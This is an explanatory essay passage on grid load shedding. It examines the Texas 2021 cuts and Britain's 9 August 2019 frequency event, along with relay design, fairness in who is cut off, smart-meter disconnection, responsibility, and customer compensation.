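Grid engineers answer that an uncontrolled collapse would harm many more people than deliberate load shedding does. For load shedding, the formula needs a small change, because the customers lose supply whether or not the danger was real. Cutting them off is then worthwhile when:

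p > harm of load shedding / harm of collapse

Suppose the cuts in Texas left 4.5 million people without power for an average of two days, or 9 million person-days. ERCOT serves about 26 million people, and its managers warned that restarting the grid after a complete collapse could have taken weeks. Two weeks without power for everyone would be 364 million person-days:

9 / 364 ≈ 2.5 per cent

Load shedding was therefore right if the chance of collapse without it was more than about 1 in 40. With frequency already below 59.4 Hz and power stations still failing, that chance was surely far higher. Better figures for the durations would change the threshold but probably not the decision.

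The case for load shedding assumes that it prevents the grid from collapsing. It did in Texas, but in Spain disconnecting customers may have pushed the voltage higher and done nothing to save the grid. The argument is also weaker for fast-trip settings. A single local line seldom threatens the whole grid, so those settings have to be justified by the fires they prevent.

Even when disconnection is clearly right, companies can make it less harmful. In 2025, PG&E provided more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries to customers at risk from its shutoffs. A battery that lasts through the outage would remove the $10,000 of medical risk in the example each time the line trips, without making the relay slower to prevent a fire. In Texas, a complete list of the gas facilities that supplied power stations would have let local companies try to keep them connected.

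## Who is cut off, and who answers for it

A list of critical sites protects them only if someone uses it when choosing which circuits to disconnect. For automatic load shedding, engineers at local electricity companies make that choice months or years ahead, when they install a relay at a substation and set the grid frequency at which it disconnects circuits. The relay follows a fixed rule and has no information about the people it cuts off.

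### How customers end up in a stage

In Britain, national rules determine how much demand each stage should remove, and local companies choose the substations. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), by E3C, a committee of officials and energy companies, reports that local companies in England and Wales assign 60 per cent of their demand to the nine stages, the last of which operates at 47.8 Hz. In Scotland the total is 40 per cent. The first Scottish relays operate at lower frequencies than those in England and Wales, 48.6 Hz in the north and 48.5 Hz in the south, so a small shortage should cut off people only in England and Wales.

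Many of the relays are at 33 kV substations, which can each supply thousands of customers. Suppose one supplies 8,000 homes, a supermarket and a dialysis clinic. When the relay operates, they all lose power at once. The company can keep the clinic connected only by exempting the whole substation, and it then has to disconnect the same amount of demand elsewhere.

The Grid Code, the technical rulebook for Britain's grid, does not require companies to spare hospitals or other essential services from automatic shedding. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) from Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that some companies consider the effect on such sites much more than others do. A separate emergency code protects listed sites, but only during planned cuts in a long shortage. Companies also keep a register of customers who depend on medical equipment and give them information and help, but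 do not guarantee their supply.

Customers in the first stage can lose power whenever the scheme operates, while those in the ninth lose it only when the grid is close to collapse. Companies could spread the risk among customers by moving substations between stages every year, but each change could introduce a wrong setting.

### The British event of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on a Friday, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Relays cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. Faults like this are routine and rarely interrupt anyone's supply, but this time several generators also stopped. The table follows Ofgem's sequence of events, with the time of the load shedding taken from MacIver and colleagues.

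| Time after the strike | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 s | Small local generators disconnect, because their protection mistakes the fault for separation from the grid | About 150 MW |
| Under 1 s | The controls of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm become unstable | 737 MW |
| About 1 s | A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant trips because its speed sensors disagree | 244 MW |
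| Within seconds | Frequency falls fast enough to disconnect more small generators | 350 to 430 MW |
| 25 s | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 Hz | |
| About 1 min | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down because of high steam pressure | 210 MW |
| Shortly afterwards | Frequency reaches 49 Hz and more small generators disconnect | About 200 MW |
| 76 s | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and load shedding begins | |
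| About 90 s | Staff at Little Barford shut down the second gas turbine | 187 MW |

The grid operator was holding reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW, but the grid lost about 1,500 MW almost at once. The relays cut off 1.15 million customers. Frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes, and the last customers got their power back at 17:37. Only the last shutdown in the table was a person's decision.

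Ofgem doubts that better performance by the reserve providers would have prevented the cuts, but MacIver and colleagues disagree. In their simulation, frequency stays above 49 Hz if every provider delivers in full. It stays above 49.5 Hz if the first 150 MW of small generators remain connected, because that prevents the later losses of small generators. The simulation closely reproduces the recorded frequency, so it is fairly strong evidence that the cuts were avoidable.

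### What the relays cut off, and what stopped by itself

Many of the services that failed that afternoon had not lost their supply. Their own protective equipment had reacted to the disturbance.

| Service | Cut off by load shedding | Stopped or switched over by its own equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two | Two |
| Airports | Newcastle, for 18 minutes | One other |
| Water | One treatment works and some pumping stations | One treatment works |
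| Railways | Power for the Wirral line near Liverpool, three London stations, at least two signalling sites | About 60 trains in and around London |
| Industry | None reported | An oil refinery and a chemical plant |

Backup power started at all four hospitals and at Newcastle airport. At some pumping stations it did not start automatically, and about 3,000 customers had low water pressure. Ofgem says load shedding was thought to have affected eight rail signalling sites, while E3C attributes only two to it and says the cause at the other six was still under investigation.

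The trains caused the most disruption. They shut down at 49 Hz, before load shedding began, although the overhead lines still had power. The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, which then operated the grid, says drivers restarted about half of the 60 affected trains and the others needed a technician with a laptop. Ofgem later put the number that needed a technician at 22. Railway companies cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

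The rail standard only required trains to run normally between 49 and 51 Hz. The train company said it had ordered trains that could run briefly at 48.5 Hz, and a recent software change had left some drivers unable to reset the trains. Exempting the railway from load shedding would not have helped these passengers.

### Why 900 megawatts gave only 350

Load shedding disconnected about 900 MW of demand, but the national grid gained only about 350 MW of relief. The published figures differ slightly:

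| Source | Demand disconnected | Relief to the national grid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem | 892 MW | 350 MW | 542 MW |
| National Grid ESO | 931 MW | 350 MW | 581 MW |
| MacIver and colleagues | 931 MW | About 330 MW | About 600 MW |

The usual explanation is that relays can cut off local generators along with customers, as described earlier for Vermont. If a circuit has 10 MW of demand and 6 MW of generation, disconnecting it reduces the load on the rest of the grid by only 4 MW.

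However, Ofgem describes its 892 MW as net demand. If the companies had already subtracted the generation on those circuits, the missing 550 MW or so must have come from generators elsewhere. E3C does not rule out another, unidentified cause. Most local companies recorded generation only every half hour, so their records can't show which explanation is right.

If local generation explains the difference, disconnecting many of these people did little to help the grid. At the same average demand per customer, disconnecting only circuits without generators would have provided 350 MW of relief while cutting off about 450,000 customers instead of 1.15 million. The relays also disconnected some of the companies that were supplying reserve power.

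NESO's *System Operability Framework* records that the operator's July 2017 analysis had already identified local generation as a threat to the scheme. *Measures of the System Defence Plan*, part of the EU emergency rules that Britain kept in law, also requires companies to take dispersed generation into account when they install the relays.

Scott and Cunningham (2021), in *System HILP Event Demand Disconnection (SHEDD)*, compared remedies for the grid operator and a local company. They thought companies could, within two to four years, block relays on circuits that are sending power to the grid. The expert panel later recommended the same step after the Iberian blackout. Moving relays down to 11 kV would allow a finer choice of circuits but would take five to seven years and cost much more. Ingham (2021), in *Enhanced LFDD*, describes a trial in north-west England that uses existing relays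 at smaller substations for this purpose.

### Who paid, and what has changed

The owners of Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each paid £4.5 million because their plants had not stayed connected after the fault. Two local companies with the same owner, Eastern Power Networks and South Eastern Power Networks, paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers without waiting for the operator's instruction. Reconnecting too early could have pulled the frequency down again.

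All four payments were voluntary, and Ofgem made no formal legal finding. The £10.5 million went to a fund that gives grants to charities, not to the people who had lost power. Divided among them, it would have come to about £9 each.

Ofgem also set out nine actions. It asked the operator to review how much reserve the rules require, and the industry to review load shedding from scratch. It said it would consider requiring companies, through their licences, to treat customers fairly when cutting them off. Since 2023, local companies' licences have included a general duty to treat household customers fairly.

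The Hornsea 1 software was updated the next day. By July 2020, owners had changed the protection on almost 8 GW of the about 11 GW of small generators thought to be at risk, according to MacIver and colleagues. Since 2021 the operator has also published a regular assessment of which losses it will cover and what that costs.

The newest change concerns planned cuts during a forecast shortage. *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026), from NESO, the public body that now operates the grid, describes a protocol that rotates these cuts so that no customer loses power repeatedly. Local companies would get seven or eight hours' notice. Ofgem approved the protocol in *GC0176 Grid Code and DCRP/MP/25/06 Distribution Code proposed changes*, with a start date of 13 August 2026. The protocol does not apply to automatic shedding, which happens too fast for a rota.

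### Whether the cuts fall fairly

The official reports on 2019 break down the customers who lost power by region, but not by income or by urban or rural location. The regional figures are very uneven. London's local network and Yorkshire's each serve roughly 2.3 million customers, but about 240,000 lost power in London, or one in ten, compared with about 10,600 in Yorkshire, or one in 200.

Ofgem's main explanation for the companies that cut too little is that some relays did not operate. Frequency only just reached 48.8 Hz, and the rules allow relays a small margin of error, so whether a household kept its power could depend on how precise a relay was. In southern Scotland, where load shedding should not have begun until frequency fell to 48.5 Hz, a wrong setting cut off another 23,000 customers.

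Most research on income, race and power cuts comes from the United States. *Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) used night-time satellite images to see which areas went dark in February 2021. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas, but income made little difference. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm of 2021 and its managed power outage* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022), however, found greater disruption in poorer areas of the county that contains Houston.

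Neither study shows that anyone chose circuits by race or income. Satellite images can't distinguish a deliberate cut from a fallen line. A neutral rule can also produce an unequal result. If a company spares every circuit with a hospital or a fire station, people who live near those buildings keep their power, and the cuts fall on everyone else. In Texas the cuts were so large that some companies had too few circuits left to rotate the outages, and customers on unprotected circuits had no power for days.

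Poorer areas may also wait longer for repairs. Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, studied eight hurricanes in the south-eastern United States. Outages lasted about 6 per cent longer for every tenth of the way down a ranking of counties by social and economic status. Because the study covers storm damage and repair, it provides little evidence about who is chosen for load shedding.

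Rural customers in Britain could gain from the proposed redesign. Wind and solar farms are mostly in the countryside, so relays that avoid circuits with local generation would move power cuts towards the towns. This makes sense technically because fewer people need to lose power, but the same urban circuits might then be cut off every time.

Economists would choose using the "value of lost load", an estimate of what an hour of supply is worth to each kind of customer. Scott and Cunningham would use it only to break a tie between otherwise similar substations. Feizifar, Abdulhadi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of low frequency demand disconnection impact on network operability*, note that the Grid Code does not permit ranking customers by willingness to pay. There is good reason for caution, since a poor household may offer little for an hour of electricity even if it needs the power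 badly.

### Cutting off single homes

British smart meters contain a switch that the energy supplier can operate remotely, usually to change a customer to prepayment. In principle, a company could use these switches to disconnect homes one by one, while keeping the power on for clinics and anyone who relies on a ventilator.

Commands sent to a million meters would arrive too late to stop a fall in frequency that lasts a few seconds. For automatic shedding, each meter would have to measure frequency and disconnect the supply by itself. Remote commands suit planned cuts much better.

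A meter can also limit the power a home draws instead of disconnecting it. In 2023 the South African power company Eskom began a trial in Fourways, a suburb of Johannesburg, that limited homes to 10 amperes when a shortage would otherwise have required cutting them off completely. At 230 volts that is 2.3 kilowatts, enough for lights, a refrigerator and most medical devices, but not for an oven. If 2,000 homes would each have used 4 kilowatts on a cold evening, the limit reduces demand by 3.4 megawatts while keeping their lights on.

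The main objection is security. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010) that remote switches in millions of homes would give an attacker a way to cut off a country's electricity. They suggested requiring several parties to approve a command, limiting how many homes anyone can disconnect at once, and letting people override the switch locally. Britain's system checks for unusual numbers of commands, but a limit low enough to stop an attack could also prevent the legitimate disconnection of a million homes.

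People may also reasonably distrust the purpose of a remote switch in their smart meter, because one installed for emergencies could be used to collect debts, or the reverse. In 2023 Ofgem told suppliers to stop forcing customers onto prepayment meters after reporters found debt agents breaking into vulnerable people's homes. Homes without a working smart meter would escape the cuts. The lists of people with medical needs are incomplete, so a system that relied on them would still disconnect some patients.

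Choosing individual homes also requires more decisions about people. If a machine-learning controller chose, a household might find it very hard to discover why it was chosen. A simple published rule, such as limiting every home equally and exempting registered patients, would achieve most of the benefit without AI.

### Responsibility without a decision in the moment

Nobody decided on 9 August to cut off 1.15 million customers, but people had made the earlier decisions that led to it.

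| Who | Earlier decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW | Ofgem found no breach that contributed, but kept the operator's use of the standard under review |
| Generator owners | Ran plants that could not stay connected through the fault | £9 million in voluntary payments |
| Equipment makers | Supplied the wind farm's controls and the trains' protection | Software updates |
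| Local companies | Chose the circuits and the relays | Payments only for reconnecting too early |
| Standard-setters and Ofgem | Gave owners years to replace oversensitive protection on small generators | Reviews and a faster programme of changes |

The operator's position is the most debatable. Its policy was to allow for the loss of small generators after a fault when lightning or another factor raised the risk, or when doing so was economic. There were lightning storms that afternoon. Ofgem also found that a different fault, near Saltend in Yorkshire, could have removed at least 1,600 MW, again more than the reserves covered. The operator did not think the security standard obliged it to cover small generators. If it was right, much of the responsibility lies with the people who wrote and approved the standard.

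The equipment makers faced few consequences. The wind farm's manufacturer already had a software update ready for a related problem, and the owner had planned to install it a few days later. Ofgem also received information that some small generators may have factory settings their owners don't know about. It is hard to hold owners responsible for such settings unless manufacturers have to disclose them.

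Philosophers distinguish two ways responsibility can disappear. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no one seems to answer for it. This describes August 2019 well. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that learning machines create a further difficulty because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do.

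When a relay disconnects customers, investigators can find out who chose its setting. With a learned controller, they could still find out who approved it, which data were used and how it was tested, but perhaps not why it disconnected one street and spared the next. The company that puts the controller into service should therefore accept responsibility for its decisions beforehand. A named manager could already accept responsibility for load shedding today by signing a yearly list of the circuits to be disconnected, with a reason for every exemption.

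### What customers are owed

A British household that lost power for 45 minutes was owed no compensation. The Electricity (Standards of Performance) Regulations 2015 generally required a local company to pay a household £75 if it failed to restore supply within 12 hours in normal weather, and £35 for each further 12 hours. These amounts have since risen. For planned rota cuts, payment starts only after a total of 24 hours. Rail passengers delayed that evening, however, could claim compensation in the usual way.

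A customer can also sue, but will seldom recover much. The standard connection contract excludes liability for losses from causes beyond the company's reasonable control and for most of a business's lost profits. English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), builders cut a power cable, which stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the ruined metal and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal it could have melted during the rest of the power cut.

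If a relay is defective, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make its manufacturer liable for injury or for damage to private property, without proof of negligence. The Act would not cover a sound relay that an engineer had set badly.

Customers in Texas have had even less success in court. Thousands sued after the power cuts of February 2021. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT, the grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which normally protects government bodies from such claims. The same year, a state appeals court decided that power station owners owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying electricity.

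That left customers with claims against the local companies that opened the circuits. The companies' approved terms of service largely protect them from claims of ordinary negligence over interruptions, so the customers alleged gross negligence and intentional nuisance. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court rejected the nuisance claims and found the gross negligence claims inadequate as written, but allowed the customers to revise them. Making companies liable for every emergency cut could lead an operator to hesitate while the grid collapsed. That risk is a reason to protect companies from liability for the decision to shed load, but not for years of poor preparation.

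A small fixed payment, made automatically, would avoid most of these arguments because customers could be compensated for a cut that protected everyone else without anyone having to prove fault. If all 892 MW had been off for the full 45 minutes in 2019, customers would have lost 669 megawatt-hours. London Economics estimated in 2013 that lost supply in Britain was worth about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, which gives about £11 million, or £10 per customer. That would not cover a spoiled batch at a factory or an injury, so serious losses would still need a separate claim.

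Notice and explanation are easier to provide. After the 2019 power cut in Britain, the grid operator made its first public statement at 18:27, 50 minutes after the last customers had their power back. By then local companies and railways had already told the public that the national grid was to blame. No one can warn customers during a fall in frequency that lasts 76 seconds, but companies can tell them beforehand that automatic cuts are possible, as Ofgem recommended. A Texas law passed in 2021 requires companies to explain to customers how load shedding works and how to register as a patient who depends on electricity, although registration does not guarantee supply.

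NESO keeps the full rotation protocol secret for security reasons, and a public map of every relay could help an attacker. A company can still tell each customer privately which stage applies to their address. Britain already gives households a code letter that identifies their group for planned rota cuts. Telling customers their stage for automatic shedding would let a clinic in the first stage buy a generator before it needs one, or ask the company to reconsider.
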